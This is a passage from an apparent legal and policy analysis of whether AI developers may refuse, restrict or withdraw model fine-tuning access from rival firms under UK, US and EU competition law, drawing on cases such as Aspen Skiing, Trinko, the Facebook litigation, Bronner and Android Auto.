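**Choice.** Customers should be able to use several suppliers and switch between them without undue restriction. A vetted tier could conflict with this principle in how it treats the customers it accepts. If a developer admitted the contract-review firm only on the condition that the firm not train a competitor's model, it would be using scarce access to limit the firm's choice of suppliers. The firm would also find it hard to leave if it could not take its training examples and grader with it. An adapter that fits only one model is a technical barrier to switching, and the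 CMA accepted that such barriers will never disappear entirely.

The no-rivals condition fits badly with the fair dealing principle against anti-competitive self-preferencing, because it excludes customers for competing with the developer. Withdrawing access after a customer launches a rival product is nearly as hard to defend, unless the developer can point to another change, such as a breach of the developer's safety rules. An invitation-only tier may be fair if the developer selects customers by risk or by order of application. It would conflict with the principle if the developer kept turning down competitors with the same safeguards as other applicants and customers suffered as a result.

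The CMA's transparency principle concerns the risks and limitations of models, so it does not clearly require a developer to publish its admission criteria. It applies more directly to what developers tell customers about the models they are using. Anthropic's abandoned plan for hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 would have conflicted with it, as would giving outsiders a weaker version of a model to tune without telling them.

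**Accountability.** Each company should take responsibility for the part of the process it controls. The CMA noted that when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the developer knows less about the customer's data and how the model will behave in the customer's business. The two companies therefore share responsibility for the results. Of the principles, this one best supports vetting, since a developer can hardly take responsibility for a tuned model if it knows nothing about who is training it or why. It justifies asking about the customer's data, purpose and security, but not whether the customer sells a competing product.

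The principles are in tension with one another, and the CMA did not rank them. A developer could satisfy most of them by offering a tier in which it checks every applicant for the same risks and publishes what it checks. The principles give much less guidance on how strict those checks may be, which is what a dispute would probably be about.

### Later work by the two agencies

In 2024 the CMA opened formal merger inquiries into Microsoft's deal with the developer Inflection AI and into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and by January 2025 it had closed all three, as the FTC noted. It cleared the Inflection deal. It decided that the two Anthropic partnerships did not qualify for merger review, and in March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It therefore never ruled on whether the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships harm competition.

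A separate CMA investigation into cloud services ended in July 2025 with a recommendation that the agency consider investigating Amazon and Microsoft under its new powers over designated firms. A new investigation could eventually affect the terms on which the two companies sell AI services, but the completed one was about cloud infrastructure, not who may tune a model.

The press reported in late 2024 that the FTC had opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft that included its cloud and AI businesses. The FTC's best-known later work on AI developers has been about consumers. In September 2025 it used its 6(b) power again to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta, how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. Another inquiry into AI developers, which became public in September 2026, reportedly also concerns risks to consumers rather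 than competition. The FTC and the Justice Department also have a joint inquiry into collaborations between competitors.

### The evidence that is still missing

The FTC studied the relationship between cloud companies and AI developers, which is one step up the supply chain from the relationship between developers and the firms that build on their models. The FTC's data end in September 2024, about three months before the press reported OpenAI's first research program for reinforcement fine-tuning. The CMA looked at application companies, but mostly asked how they reach users and which models they can choose. Neither agency compared tuned frontier models with the alternatives or examined who applied for customization and who was refused.

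An agency cannot tell from a rejection letter alone whether a refusal was harmful. It also needs to know whether the rejected firm went on to train an open-weight model and kept its customers, or lost them to the developer's own tool.

Most of the missing records belong to developers and cloud companies, which have little reason to publish them. The FTC could use section 6(b) to order these companies to hand over applications, decisions and internal discussions, as it did with the partnership contracts. It would have to move quickly. The partnership study took almost a year from the first orders to publication. If a study of the same length had begun when OpenAI announced its private beta for tuning GPT-5, it would have come out less than three months before OpenAI removes the model from its API.

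## Must a developer deal with rivals under US law?

US law usually lets a developer refuse to deal with rivals, even if it is a monopolist. The main exception applies when a monopolist stops supplying a rival at a cost to itself that makes sense only as a way to exclude that rival. Of the three test cases, only withdrawal could realistically fit this exception.

No US court seems to have ruled on a refusal to supply an AI model, and nobody seems to have filed a complaint about one. The best-known antitrust suit between AI companies is about access to iPhone users, not access to OpenAI's models. Elon Musk accused Apple and OpenAI of teaming up to thwart competition (Liedtke, 2025, *Musk sues Apple and OpenAI, accusing them of being ‘monopolists’ in AI*). Apple had made ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone's operating system, according to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust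 lawsuit*. The nearest precedents for refusals to supply a model concern ski lifts, power lines, phone networks and social media.

### Monopoly power comes first

In 1919 the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Colgate, a soap maker that refused to supply dealers who undercut its suggested prices. The Court upheld a trader's right to choose its customers, unless the trader's purpose was to create or maintain a monopoly. It still treated this right as the general rule in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), usually called *Trinko*.

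Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it unlawful to "monopolize" or "attempt to monopolize". To prove monopolization, a plaintiff must show that a firm has monopoly power (a high and lasting degree of market power) and that it gained or kept that power through exclusionary conduct rather than through a better product, business skill or luck. Having a monopoly is lawful by itself, and so is charging monopoly prices. The Supreme Court regards the chance to charge such prices as something that helps attract innovators.

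Judges deciding whether a firm has a monopoly usually look first at its market share. In a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand considered 90 percent enough, doubted that 60 or 64 percent would be, and ruled out 33 percent. Menlo Ventures estimates that the leading developer had 40 percent of companies' API spending in 2025 and 55 percent in 2026, both below the 60 percent that Hand doubted was enough.

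Those figures cover ordinary access. If a court treated customization of closed models as a separate market, it might find that one firm, possibly Google, has a much higher share.

A high market share is also weak evidence of monopoly power if competitors can quickly take it away. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled against the FTC in its monopoly case against Meta because the agency had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly. AI developers can point to even faster changes in who leads their market.

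Attempted monopolization covers firms that don't yet have a monopoly. The plaintiff must prove exclusionary conduct, a specific intent to monopolize and a "dangerous probability" of success. The contract-review firm might argue that a developer is using its model to take over the market for contract-review tools. But in Trinko the U.S. Supreme Court said that a plaintiff who accuses a firm of using power in one market to win another must show a dangerous probability that the firm will monopolize the second, so the claim would fail against a developer with one of ten good contract-review tools. The claim would also be difficult in coding, where Brookings reported roughly equal shares for Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor.

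### How the exception narrowed

Plaintiffs' strongest win came in a 1973 case about Otter Tail, an electricity company that served small towns. When some towns wanted to replace it with municipal systems, Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or carry other suppliers' power over its lines, saying it needed the lines for its own customers. According to a 2008 U.S. Department of Justice report, later withdrawn, the Supreme Court found no engineering obstacle and concluded that Otter Tail had refused solely to protect its monopoly.

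In the 1985 case Aspen Skiing, Ski Co. owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller firm, Highlands, owned the fourth. For most seasons since 1962, skiers had been able to buy a joint ticket that covered every mountain. Ski Co. then offered to continue the joint ticket only if Highlands accepted 12.5 percent of the revenue, well below its historical share. One of Ski Co.'s directors said he had wanted an offer that Highlands "could not accept".

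When the joint ticket ended, Highlands offered to buy Ski Co.'s lift tickets at full price and package them with its own. Ski Co. refused and also turned away skiers carrying Highlands vouchers backed by money in a local bank. Highlands' share of Aspen skiing fell from 20.5 percent to 11 percent in four years.

The jury awarded Highlands $2.5 million, which was tripled under antitrust law, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Ski Co. had given up ticket sales and annoyed its own customers without a believable business reason. It complained that nobody could properly monitor use of the joint ticket, but it used much the same method to count skiers and divide revenue among its own three mountains.

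Trinko limited that precedent. Congress had ordered Verizon, New York's local phone company, to share its network with competitors. A customer of one competitor sued, alleging that Verizon filled competitors' orders late, or only after its own. Regulators had already made Verizon pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to competitors, but the Court held that the customer had no antitrust claim.

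The Court placed Aspen Skiing "at or near the outer boundary" of section 2 and explained why Verizon's case was different. Verizon had never dealt with these competitors voluntarily, so the Court could not infer its motives from its reluctance to serve them. The law also based Verizon's price on cost, whereas Ski Co. had refused to sell even at its own retail price. Verizon did not sell these parts of its network to anyone else and had to build new systems to share them. An invitation-only tuning service falls between the two cases, because the developer already sells it to some customers but may have to assign engineers to each new one.

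The 2009 linkLine decision extended this reasoning to prices. Internet providers complained that AT&T charged them so much for wholesale access that they could not match its retail prices. The Court held that a firm with no duty to deal has no duty to offer terms that leave its rivals a profit. By that logic, a developer that may refuse to tune a model for a rival may also charge the rival more or offer it only an old model.

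Two appeals courts then narrowed the exception further. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), Microsoft had shared some Windows 95 interfaces with other software makers before the system's release and then withdrew them, which hurt Novell's WordPerfect. The Tenth Circuit ruled for Microsoft because Novell had not shown that Microsoft gave up short-term profits, since withholding the interfaces helped Microsoft sell its own office software right away.

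In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), the Ninth Circuit let Qualcomm license its patents to phone makers while refusing licences to competing chipmakers. Qualcomm earned more by licensing phone makers, and it treated all competing chipmakers alike. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, where federal courts must follow the Ninth Circuit.

Judge James Boasberg drew these decisions together in the *NY v. Facebook decision* (2021). A plaintiff who has established monopoly power must also show that:

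1. the monopolist used to deal with the rival voluntarily and presumably at a profit;
2. it still sells the product to other customers in a similar position;
3. it stopped at a short-term loss, with no conceivable reason except to drive out a competitor in the long run.

The third requirement protects refusals that pay off quickly. In the invented example of the rival toolmaker, refusing left the developer $1.4 million better off, so it sacrificed nothing, however badly the refusal hurt the rival. In the version where the rival had a good substitute, the developer lost money by refusing, which looks like a sacrifice, but the substitute is also evidence that the developer has no monopoly.

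A plaintiff can sometimes meet both requirements. Suppose the rival loses half its $30 million in sales, but only a fifth of the lost business goes to the developer, while the other customers go back to reviewing contracts by hand. The developer earns $1.8 million on the business it wins but gives up the $4 million it made from supplying the rival, so refusing costs it $2.2 million in the first year. An internal plan to recover that money by raising prices after the rival closes would be strong evidence for the plaintiff.

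*The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech*, a 2022 Yale Law Journal article, criticizes the sacrifice test as inconsistent with the standard for exclusion it is supposed to apply. It proposes that courts instead consider the effect on investment and whether a workable remedy exists. One reason to accept the criticism is that a refusal that harms competition passes the test if it is immediately profitable, while a less harmful one may fail.

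### Facebook's ban on copying its core functions

The closest precedent for a no-rivals condition is the states' case against Facebook. Facebook had opened a set of APIs, called Facebook Platform, to outside developers, and by May 2013 more than 10 million apps and websites had connected to it. One tool let users of a new app find Facebook friends who also had the app. This let competing apps grow through Facebook's network, and at first Facebook welcomed them.

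In 2013 Facebook began requiring developers to get its permission before using Platform to promote "a product or service that replicates a core Facebook product or service", or to export user data to one. The states named seven apps that Facebook had cut off or blocked between 2013 and 2015. Most had been using Platform for some time, but Facebook blocked the video app Vine within hours of its launch.

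Anthropic's ban on using its services to build a competing product has much the same structure. Both rules apply to companies that build on the platform and let the owner make exceptions. A rule that barred rivals only from customizing models would raise the same legal question.

Forty-six states, the District of Columbia and Guam sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020. Judge Boasberg dismissed the case without a trial, taking the states' factual allegations as true. The D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal in *State of New York v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2023). It saw Facebook's 2013 rule as a refusal to cooperate with competitors, and held that condemning the rule would mean forcing a dominant firm to lend them its facilities.

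The D.C. Circuit said the Aspen Skiing exception did not cover Facebook's rule as applied to apps it had not dealt with before. Boasberg cited Vine as an example of a plainly lawful refusal. It made no difference that Facebook had a written policy against competitors or that the policy might discourage app developers from becoming competitors. An AI developer that announces it will not tune models for companies with rival products could rely on both points.

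Neither court decided whether Facebook had acted lawfully when it cut off apps that were already connected. Judge Boasberg wrote that some of those decisions "might have violated" section 2. The states lost this part of the case because they had asked for an injunction, a court order about future conduct, and the most recent cut-off had happened five years before they sued. Facebook had dropped the rule in 2018, and many of the affected apps no longer existed. The states had not asked for damages, which private plaintiffs can claim if they sue within four years.

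The D.C. Circuit also considered the seven apps insignificant next to 10 million. This is the weakest part of its reasoning, since a dominant firm can protect its position by excluding only the few companies that might replace it. A developer that admitted 500 firms to its tuning program but rejected the two most likely to challenge its own tool for legal work could harm competition more than if it had rejected 50 others.

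*Amicus Brief in the Matter of State of New York et al* (2022), from the technology policy institute ITIF, pointed out that access to Facebook's Platform was free, so Facebook gave up no profit by ending it. That argument helped Facebook, but it would be less useful to an AI developer because AI developers charge for their models. A developer that cuts off a paying customer loses revenue at once, which helps a plaintiff begin to prove that it sacrificed profit.

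### Turning away a rival or restricting a customer

The states also argued that Facebook had attached unlawful conditions to access. They relied on *Lorain Journal* (1951), in which a dominant local newspaper in Ohio refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new radio station. The newspaper lost the case. It had pressured the station's customers to stay away, which went further than refusing to help the station.

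The states compared this with a 2011 Facebook rule against linking to competing social networks. Based on the rule's full text, the courts found that it covered only apps running inside Facebook's own site, so a developer could still build a separate version of the same app for a competing network. The D.C. Circuit added that the states had not shown that the rule closed off a substantial part of the market to Facebook's competitors.

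A few versions of an AI developer's terms show where the line falls:

- "We do not tune models for companies that sell contract-review tools." This is a refusal to deal, and the Facebook decisions protect it.
- "We will tune a model for you if you do not tune one with Google." This restricts the customer's dealings with a competing supplier, as in *Lorain Journal*, and the plaintiff doesn't need to prove any past dealing.
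- "We will tune a model for your translation service if you stop selling your contract-review tool." This is harder, because the condition removes a competitor from the market.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief of the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2022) argued that conditions like the third differ from refusals because they can persuade a company not to compete. Boasberg had anticipated this argument, answering that a firm can describe any refusal to deal with competitors as an offer to deal with anyone who doesn't compete. His point holds for a company whose only product is contract review, which can't meet the third condition and stay in business, so the condition amounts to a refusal. But a company with several products may well give one up to meet the condition, which is the effect the brief described, and its customers then have one fewer tool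 to choose from.

The D.C. Circuit sided with Boasberg, but its rulings bind only the federal courts in Washington, D.C. Even if a judge accepted the Justice Department's distinction, the plaintiff would still need to prove monopoly power and harm to competition. A vetted tier with 20 customers might close off too little of the market to harm competition, unless those 20 include the largest buyers of competing models.

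### Essential facilities, self-preferencing and section 5

Some lower courts have recognized a duty to share an "essential facility". In the best-known version, from a 1983 case between the phone companies MCI and AT&T, the plaintiff must show that a monopolist controls the facility, that a competitor can't practically duplicate it, and that the monopolist denied access it could have provided. This doctrine would suit an excluded firm better than the Aspen Skiing test, since the firm wouldn't have to show past dealing or that the monopolist sacrificed short-term profits.

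However, the Supreme Court said in *Trinko* that it had never recognized the doctrine, and declined either to adopt or to reject it. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) says the Court cast doubt on the doctrine's future and defers too much to monopolists' decisions about whom to supply. Even in a court that accepts the doctrine, the contract-review firm would have to explain why it could not tune an open-weight model. Its argument would be stronger if tests showed that no open-weight model could do the job, or if the government banned the Chinese models that most excluded firms would use.

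Self-preferencing is not a separate offence under US law. In Trinko, the plaintiff alleged that Verizon served its own customers first, and the Supreme Court analysed this as a refusal to deal. The D.C. Circuit took the same approach in the Facebook case to the claim that Facebook had degraded rivals' content. If a developer tunes its newest model for its own contract tool but sells outsiders tuning only on an older model, a court would probably ask whether the developer had any duty to sell them the newer version.

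Ramzanali and Rajan write that nothing in current law stops OpenAI from favouring Harvey, in which its fund has invested, over other legal start-ups. That is close to right if OpenAI does no more than favour Harvey, but it could still break the law if, for example, it had monopoly power and required its customers to avoid other model developers.

The FTC can also use Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition". The Supreme Court has accepted that this covers some conduct the Sherman Act does not. In a November 2022 policy statement, the FTC said it need not prove monopoly power in a defined market before challenging coercive or exclusionary conduct that tends to harm competition. If courts agreed, the FTC could act against a developer with a 40 percent market share.

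Older decisions suggest that a developer might not have to. In 1980 the Second Circuit overturned an FTC order against the publisher of the *Official Airline Guide*, a flight schedule listing with a monopoly. The publisher had refused to list small commuter airlines' connecting flights alongside those of larger airlines. It did not compete with the airlines, and the court held that even a monopolist could choose whom to deal with if it was not trying to restrain competition or extend its monopoly. A developer that sells no legal-tech products could use this decision to defend an arbitrary choice among legal-tech start-ups, but the decision would help less if the developer sold such a product itself.

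In 1984 the same court ruled that the FTC needed evidence that a company had an anticompetitive purpose or lacked an independent, legitimate business reason for its conduct. A developer with a genuine safety reason would cite that decision.

An excluded firm can't sue under section 5. It would have to persuade the FTC to act, and a successful case usually ends in an order to stop the conduct, not compensation. Section 5 also bans deceptive practices, which could matter if a developer secretly gave some customers a worse model or misled them about their access. To prove deception, the FTC would not have to show that the developer and the customer were competitors.

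### Why courts hold back

In Trinko the Court gave its reasons for caution:

- A firm may invest less if it has to share the results, and its competitors may not bother to build their own.
- Judges would have to set prices and other terms.
- Negotiations between competitors could turn into collusion.

The first concern is serious for frontier models, which cost a great deal to train. A developer that had to let every competitor tune its newest model might stop offering tuning to outsiders, or keep its best model for its own products. An excluded firm that can't demand access to a closed model may also have a stronger reason to train an open-weight one, as Cursor did.

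But a developer that sells tuning can set a price that helps cover the cost of the original model. The investment argument is weakest when the developer already sells the same service to others at a profit. Application companies also invest, and one that expects to lose access as soon as its product succeeds has less reason to spend money on training examples and a grader.

The U.S. Department of Justice argued that digital platforms differ from Verizon's phone network. It said Facebook could add an app at almost no cost, already gave millions of developers access on standard terms, and benefited from what they built. In its view, a court could strike down a restriction without setting prices or running the platform.

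That argument fits self-serve tuning fairly well, because the developer has a published price and a working system, and a judge could order it to treat the excluded firm like any other customer. It fits a bespoke service less well. When the developer's researchers help design the grader and inspect the results, a judge would have to decide how much of their time the rival gets, and how soon. Training in either kind of service also uses computing power that the developer may have to take from someone else.

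The Justice Department also disputed that every plaintiff must prove past dealing. It pointed out that past dealing had played no part in Otter Tail, and that the Seventh Circuit treated the Aspen Skiing factors as guides in a 2020 case against Comcast. Kades, in *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Michael Kades Antitrust Division Delivers Remarks*, similarly criticized how courts read Trinko. This is a reasonable reading of the Supreme Court's decisions, since Trinko left room for new exceptions. But a plaintiff who relies on it would be asking most courts to go further than they have been willing to go.

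### The three test cases

**Invitation only** is probably lawful. If the contract-review firm has never customized the developer's models, there is no past dealing to end. The result could change if the developer invited the firm only on condition that it avoid competing models.

The case is harder if the firm spent two years tuning GPT-4.1 and was then not invited to tune GPT-5. The firm would argue that the developer had ended a profitable relationship, while the developer would argue that GPT-5 tuning was a new product it had never sold to the firm. No court seems to have decided this question for AI models. Evidence that other GPT-4.1 customers moved to the new service automatically would help the firm.

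**The no-rivals condition** is also probably lawful when the developer applies it to new customers. The Facebook decisions involved a very similar condition, and under Qualcomm, treating all rivals alike counts in the developer's favour. According to Judge Boasberg, several lawful refusals do not together make an unlawful scheme, though the Justice Department wanted courts to assess such conduct as a whole. A past relationship is the fact most likely to change the result. If the developer enters the legal market and then applies the condition to firms it already supplies, each of them has a withdrawal claim.

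**Withdrawal** can be unlawful, but only if the firm proves monopoly power and everything on Boasberg's list. Suppose the developer has 80 percent of a properly defined market. It tunes models for the contract-review firm at a profit, then cuts the firm off a week after the firm launches a rival product, while still serving other legal customers. The firm offers to pay the full listed price, as Highlands did, and the developer refuses. Internal messages show that the developer expects to lose money until the firm closes. A court could well find a violation on those facts.

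The claim may fail if any one of these facts is missing. *Novell* protects the developer if it wins enough customers to come out ahead in the first year. If it had a real shortage of computing power, it would have a conceivable reason to stop the tuning other than excluding the rival. A developer that stops the tuning but keeps selling ordinary access could also argue that it never stopped dealing with the firm.

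When Windsurf lost access to Claude in June 2025, it was an existing customer and said it was willing to pay, both of which would help a refusal-to-deal claim. The documented dispute, however, was about ordinary access rather than customization. Anthropic also received only about 40 percent of companies' API spending that year, so a section 2 claim would probably have failed for lack of monopoly power before a court considered Anthropic's motives.

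OpenAI's threat to stop supplying Cursor also raises a question about motive. In Aspen Skiing, the Supreme Court quoted the legal scholar Robert Bork, who considered it evidence of predatory intent if a firm used a refusal to deal as a threat and relented once its rival gave in. OpenAI relented after SpaceX accepted stronger protections for OpenAI's models. If it had instead relented in exchange for a promise that Cursor would stop competing with Codex, the threat would look much more predatory.

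A plaintiff with a good withdrawal claim would also have to move quickly, because the developer might retire the model before a court ruled, making an order to restore access useless. Damages would be the more realistic remedy. A winning plaintiff receives three times its proven loss, so from the day its access ends, the firm should record its lost sales and switching costs.

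## Do EU and UK law demand more?

EU law can require a dominant AI developer to customize models for a rival when US law would let it refuse. The difference is greatest when the developer built its tuning service for outside customers, because the rival then doesn't have to prove it can't compete without the service. UK law shares the older EU cases, but UK courts don't have to follow the newer ones. No court or authority in either place seems to have ruled on a refusal to customize a model.

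Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) set out a three-step assessment of whether the company is dominant, whether its conduct distorts competition, and whether that conduct is objectively justified, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it. These are the Commission's first guidelines on conduct that excludes competitors. The Commission withdrew its 2009 guidance on enforcement priorities when it adopted them on 3 September 2026, according to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU*.

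The guidelines don't bind the EU courts, and on questions the case law doesn't address, they give only the Commission's own view. Abbott (2026) objects in *Competing Too Well* that the guidelines leave the Commission a lot of room to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful exclusion. That is a fair worry for AI developers, who have no court ruling on AI models to rely on and must reason from cases about newspapers, television listings and car dashboards.

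### Which developers are dominant

A company is dominant if it can behave "to an appreciable extent independently" of its competitors and customers. The European Commission treats a market share of 50 percent or more, held over a sustained period, as sufficient evidence of dominance except in unusual circumstances. It considers dominance unlikely below 40 percent. Judge Hand doubted that even 60 percent was enough for a monopoly under US law, so a developer with 55 percent of a market could face a claim in the EU that would fail in the US.

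Anthropic's share of companies' API spending, estimated at 55 percent, only recently passed the Commission's threshold. The estimate comes largely from American companies, whereas the Commission would want figures for Europe or the world. The Commission also accepts that high shares can be short-lived in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles.

A company with a market share below 40 percent can still be dominant if customers depend on it or if its competitors have too little capacity to take them on. Several AI developers have been short of computing power. A developer with 35 percent of the market would have more power than its share suggests if its competitors had no spare chips to serve a customer it turned away. The Commission also lists large datasets and computing power among the barriers to entering the AI market.

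These shares depend on how the authority defines the market. A developer might make 80 percent of sales in customization of closed frontier models, but only 15 percent if the market also includes tuned open-weight models. It would almost certainly be dominant in the narrower market but not in the broader one, where Article 102 would leave it free to choose its customers. A dispute over whether open-weight models are substitutes could therefore end a case before anyone examines the developer's reasons for refusing a customer.

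Customers who have already tuned a model might argue for a narrower market, as Kodak's customers did in the US, because only the developer can run or retrain their models. The Commission accepts that competition among developers protects these customers only if they could compare lifetime costs when they first chose, they were likely to do so, and enough buyers would choose another developer reasonably quickly if theirs exploited existing customers. The first condition looks doubtful for a firm that picked GPT-4.1 in 2025, since it could hardly have known that OpenAI would announce the end of training a year later. Even if that condition fails, the firm would still have to prove dominance in the narrower market from other evidence.

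### Sharing what a company built for itself

The leading case on refusals to supply is *Bronner*, from 1998. Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian newspaper, *Der Standard*, and wanted a much larger publisher, Mediaprint, to deliver it through the country's only nationwide home-delivery network for newspapers. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a refusal would be abusive only if it met three conditions:

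1. It was likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access.
2. It had no objective justification.
3. The service was indispensable, meaning that no actual or potential substitute existed.

Bronner could sell his paper by post and through shops and kiosks, which were less convenient but still substitutes. He had to show that a second delivery network would not be viable even for a publisher with a circulation like Mediaprint's, not just that his own paper was too small to pay for one.

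The contract-review firm would almost certainly lose under this test. It can tune an open-weight model, and the European Commission says that a substitute normally defeats a claim of indispensability, even if it is less advantageous. A tuned frontier model might be a few points more accurate, but that doesn't make it indispensable. The firm's argument that it can't afford the engineers would fail for the same reason Bronner's argument about his circulation did.

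Three other cases concern intellectual property. In *Magill* (1995), Irish and British broadcasters each published a guide to their own programmes and refused to license their listings to a company that wanted to sell a single weekly guide covering all their programmes. The Court found the refusal abusive because it blocked a new product that viewers wanted. *IMS Health* (2004) concerned a map that divided Germany into 1,860 areas for reporting drug sales. The Court said that a competitor seeking a licence must intend to offer something new rather than essentially duplicate the owner's product.

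In *Microsoft* (2007), Microsoft had withheld information that competing server software needed to work smoothly with Windows. The EU's lower court found an abuse even though competitors had not shown exactly which new product the refusal had prevented. It was enough that Microsoft had limited technical development. Competitors didn't have to be about to disappear, and a few surviving in niches would not count as effective competition.

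These extra conditions may not apply to tuning, since the customer buys only a service and never receives the weights. If they do, the contract-review firm would be better off proposing something the developer doesn't sell, such as a tool for Danish shipping contracts, than a close copy of the developer's own product.

### Self-preferencing and open platforms

Two later judgments leave *Bronner* in place but limit when it applies. The first, *Google Shopping*, concerned Google's prominent display of its own price-comparison service in its search results while its algorithms demoted competing services. In September 2024 the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's 2017 fine of €2.4 billion, according to Mondaq's *Self-preferencing and abuse of dominance*. Google argued that its competitors had to meet the *Bronner* conditions, but the competitors still had access to search results, and the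 EU courts considered treating them worse within a service a different kind of abuse from denying them access.

Favouring one's own products is not generally unlawful, even for a dominant company. The European Commission looks at whether competitors could replace the business they got through the dominant service, and whether the difference in treatment makes sense for that service. A search engine earns trust by showing the most useful results, so it was odd for Google to demote useful ones. Many websites also expected Google to be open to everyone.

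A developer that tuned its newest model for its own contract tool while selling outsiders only an old one could face a similar claim. If it could tune the new model for outsiders safely and profitably, refusing to would make little sense for its model business. But developers promise less neutrality than search engine operators do. Anthropic's terms, for example, openly forbid customers to build competing products without approval. The developer would also say its own staff are testing the new model before it goes on sale, which is a good reason for a short delay.

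The second judgment is usually called *Android Auto*, after Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's dashboard. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the energy company Enel launched an app in Italy in 2018 that helped drivers find and reserve charging stations. Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto. Google supplied templates for media and messaging apps but had none for charging apps, and it refused. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

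The Court held that refusing access could be abusive even though Android Auto was not indispensable to Enel, whose app drivers could use on their phones. The *Bronner* condition of indispensability applies to something a company built solely for its own business. If a company developed a platform "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use it", refusing access can be abusive even when the platform would only make the other company's product more attractive. Enel also didn't have to show that its app had failed, because the app could have grown during the refusal but less than it would have with access. Conventus Law's *Italy the administrative court of appeal has confirmed the AGCM’s decision* reports that Italy's highest administrative court upheld the authority's decision after the ruling.

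The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2025) criticized the judgment for continuing to lower the threshold for intervention in digital markets. Castillo de la Torre (2025), a director in the Commission's legal service who was speaking personally, defended it in *Android Auto (C-233/23)* and considers *Bronner* an exception that some lawyers had mistaken for the general rule. The Court's reasoning on investment supports that view up to a point. A company that builds a platform for others has already planned for them to use it, so admitting one more is unlikely to disrupt its plans.

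### Does customization count as an open platform?

Ordinary API access fits the *Android Auto* description well. Developers also train models for their own applications, but not "solely" for them, since a developer that publishes prices and documentation for outside programmers clearly intends them to use the model. Under *Bronner*, a developer would probably still be allowed to refuse to share a model that it uses only internally.

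Customization is a harder case because much depends on what a court regards as the platform. If the platform is the model, tuning is a missing feature of something already open to outsiders, like the template Enel wanted. If the platform is the tuning service, a court would ask who the developer built that service for.

A self-serve tuning service, such as Google's for its Flash models, is clearly built for outsiders. Microsoft's invitation-only service for GPT-5 probably is too, although Microsoft could argue that it built the service for selected partners and never opened it to the public. Android Auto was also selective, since Google admitted only some kinds of app, and this did not help Google. One of the European Commission's examples of possible abuse is a company developing an input for others to use and then denying it to "one or more third parties".

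Bespoke work looks less like a platform. When OpenAI's researchers worked with Harvey on a custom model, they acted more like consultants than operators of a system that other customers could use. If a developer has only trained models with internal tools, those tools exist for its own business. In such cases, an excluded firm would have to persuade a court that the model itself is the platform. That argument seems weak, because Enel's template connected an app to Android Auto without changing how Android Auto worked, while tuning changes the model's behaviour.

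Castillo de la Torre suggests that the test is the company's intention when it decides to develop the platform, so internal planning documents could be important. This test also gives developers a reason to keep new tuning tools private from the start, which would leave everyone outside the company worse off. A developer that closes an existing service could still be liable, since authorities have often been suspicious of companies that stop dealing with others.

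Even if a case falls outside *Bronner*, the excluded firm must still show that the refusal departs from normal competition and is capable of harming competition. If ten good contract-review tools remain and the developer's own tool is not gaining on them, excluding one firm may not be capable of causing that harm.

### Security, time and payment

*Android Auto* also allows a dominant company to refuse access that would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or that is impossible for other technical reasons. The lack of a ready-made template does not justify refusal by itself. If neither reason applies, the company must develop the template within a reasonable time, though it can ask for appropriate payment.

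A developer would point out that further training can remove a model's safeguards. It is debatable whether this compromises the integrity of the platform, because an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so a customer that tunes a model badly doesn't damage other customers' models. The developer could reply that safeguards are part of what it sells, or that the danger is to the public, which is a separate legal ground with its own conditions. Either way, the European Commission puts the burden of proof on the dominant company and rejects vague or theoretical claims.

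A reasonable time depends on how hard the work is, how quickly the company can find the staff, and outside constraints such as regulation. A developer short of engineers could therefore make the contract-review firm wait, but it would have to answer the request, because silence can be evidence that it had no good reason to refuse. The judgment doesn't settle how to rank competing requests, such as when a developer has 200 applicants for 20 places.

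Payment can reflect the other company's needs, the actual cost of the work and the dominant company's right to an appropriate benefit. Suppose a developer spends $2 million building a safe way to tune a new model and expects 40 customers. Each customer's equal share is $50,000, plus a margin and the cost of computing. The contract-review firm, which expects to gain $100,000, might accept that. Charging this one firm the whole $2 million would amount to a refusal. The Court gave no formula for cases in between, and Van Bael & Bellis warn that negotiations over the price would be very uncertain.

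### Chatbots on WhatsApp

Authorities have already applied these ideas in an AI dispute, though it concerns distribution rather than models. Several AI companies offered chatbots inside WhatsApp through Meta's API for businesses. On 15 October 2025, Meta banned general-purpose AI assistants from that API, which left its own Meta AI as the only one on WhatsApp.

The Italian authority imposed interim measures, temporary orders that apply during an investigation (Wolters Kluwer, *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance*). The Commission opened its own case in December, which did not initially cover Italy. Meta readmitted its rivals in March 2026 for a fee. In April the Commission provisionally found that the fee amounted to another ban and extended its case to Italy (PPC Land, *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*, 2026).

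On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days. In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the Commission described Meta's conduct as refusing access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". The Commission was applying the reasoning of *Android Auto* to an API. The order was only the second time it had imposed interim measures under the EU's current enforcement rules.

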